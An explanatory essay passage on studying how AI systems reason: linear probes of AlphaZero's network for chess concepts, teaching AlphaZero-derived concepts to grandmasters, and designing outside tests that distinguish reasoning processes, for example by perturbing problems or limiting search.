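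With AlphaZero, researchers could look inside the program. It had never seen a human game, so it could not have copied any human concepts they found there. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its network for such concepts with "probes". As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, z. A probe is a weighted sum of those numbers,

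w · z + b.

McGrath and colleagues adjusted the weights w and the constant b until the sum matched a human concept as closely as possible across up to 100,000 positions. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others were scores from the engine Stockfish for things like king safety. If a probe also works on new positions, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form. As controls, the team ran the same probes on the raw description of the board and on an untrained network.

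Many human concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from either control. They usually became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The team also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from the difference in the number of each type of piece. The implied piece values approached those that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

AlphaZero's moves had already shown that it protects its king, but not whether its network keeps track of king safety or avoids danger in some other way. The probes showed that the network contains information about king safety, and gave signs that it looks ahead a little even before the search begins. In 12 positions, a probe's reading was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could take Black's queen in an exchange already under way, and the network had apparently accounted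 for the capture.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, Stockfish's score for imbalances between the two sides' pieces was readable in the early layers but not in the last one, and was almost unrelated to AlphaZero's final assessment. Researchers can also find only the concepts they look for, and most patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. Stockfish's score for threats became harder to read as AlphaZero grew stronger. These findings concern only the network, so they don't make the search through thousands of positions any more human.

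McGrath and colleagues also compared how AlphaZero and people came to choose their first moves. Entropy, the average surprisal of a choice, measures how varied the choices are. In recorded human games it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century, as players tried more openings. AlphaZero's entropy fell during training from 4.32 bits, a random choice among the 20 legal first moves, to 2.86 bits. Despite these opposite trends, people and the program came to play many of the same openings.

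The program's preferences also depended on chance. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks on a well-known opening in which experts consider two replies for Black equally good. Two networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the other reply between 85% and 90%. Someone who studied only one network might have mistaken its preference for a general feature of machine chess.

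### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes for human concepts can't find ideas that people don't have. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for those in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They began with positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one continuation to another, and looked for a direction v in the network's numbers that separated the two. In the simplest version, they chose the v with the smallest total size (the sum of its entries, ignoring signs) for which

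v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t,

where z<sup>+</sup> comes from the preferred continuation and z<sup>−</sup> from the rejected one. Keeping v small leaves most of its entries at zero, which makes it more likely to represent a single idea.

They then removed candidates that were not useful or not new:

- A concept had to be teachable to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. The weaker version trained on some positions that involved the concept and then had to find the right moves in others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
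- It also had to be easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
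|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, and White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its starting square.

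The individual ideas were familiar, but the grandmasters found the combinations new and in places "not natural". A strong player could have seen from the game alone that the bishop's detour worked. The network added a link between this position and others that look quite different, though Schut and colleagues could only roughly describe what the positions have in common. The grandmasters learned from ordinary moves in well-chosen positions without ever seeing the network's numbers, so outputs can convey an unfamiliar idea if someone knows which ones to show.

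The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is modest. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3. If rises and falls had been equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The study had no control group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement might have come from learning to expect strange moves. The experiment with the weaker AlphaZero did include such a control, and training on a concept's own positions helped considerably more than training on random ones.

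### Tests that can distinguish processes from outside

The companies have not released the models behind the proofs of 2026, so outsiders can't study them in this way. But outsiders can still choose problems on which different processes would produce different outputs. Suppose two students both say that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, but one added them one at a time and the other made 50 pairs that each add up to 101. If they have to add the numbers from 1 to a million, the first student needs 10,000 times as long and the second hardly any longer. If they get 100 numbers with no pattern, the second student loses the advantage.

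**Researchers can test how a system reasons by changing the problem and predicting the result.** They need to make the prediction first, because almost any result can be explained afterwards. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that recognized skin cancer in photographs partly by the rulers doctors had placed beside the tumours. Adding a ruler to a picture of a harmless mole would test this. In mathematics, researchers could remove an assumption that a theorem needs. A system following the argument should get stuck where the proof used that assumption, while one recalling a familiar text might carry on and "prove" something false.

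Changing a problem can show how a model solved the original only if the new version isn't simply harder. Mint reports that Claude Opus 4.6 helped the computer scientist Donald Knuth with a problem about routes. Claude solved the odd cases but failed on the even ones, and eventually could no longer write working programs to explore them. That might mean its method depended on a special feature of the odd cases, or only that the even cases were harder. Another researcher later solved the even cases with a different model.

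Measures such as error consistency compare the mistakes of people and AI systems, but systems make fewer mistakes as they improve. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* found that earlier models made human-like intuitive errors and that ChatGPT did not. This doesn't show whether ChatGPT's process is more or less like a person's, since careful people also avoid these errors. Researchers then need harder problems that both people and models still get wrong.

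**One test is to limit time or search.** If a program's unusual moves come only from deep search, shortening the search should make them more human-like. But even the shallowest versions of Stockfish did not play like weak human players. For language models, researchers can restrict or extend the written reasoning. Wang cites a 2026 study in which more reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy on five of six tasks. If people do better on those tasks with more time, and the models had room to improve, then extra tokens probably don't help models the way extra time helps people.

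**Transfer to new problems.** Someone who has understood a method can usually apply it to a problem that looks different. Gowers told Mint that language models have trouble using what they learned from one problem on another. To test this, researchers could give a new proof to both specialists and a model, then give them a problem from another field that needs the same idea. Control groups would get the problem without the proof. If the proof helps the specialists much more than the model, the model has probably learned less of the general idea. If specialists also rarely make the connection, the model's failure to make it would not be evidence that it reasons differently from humans.
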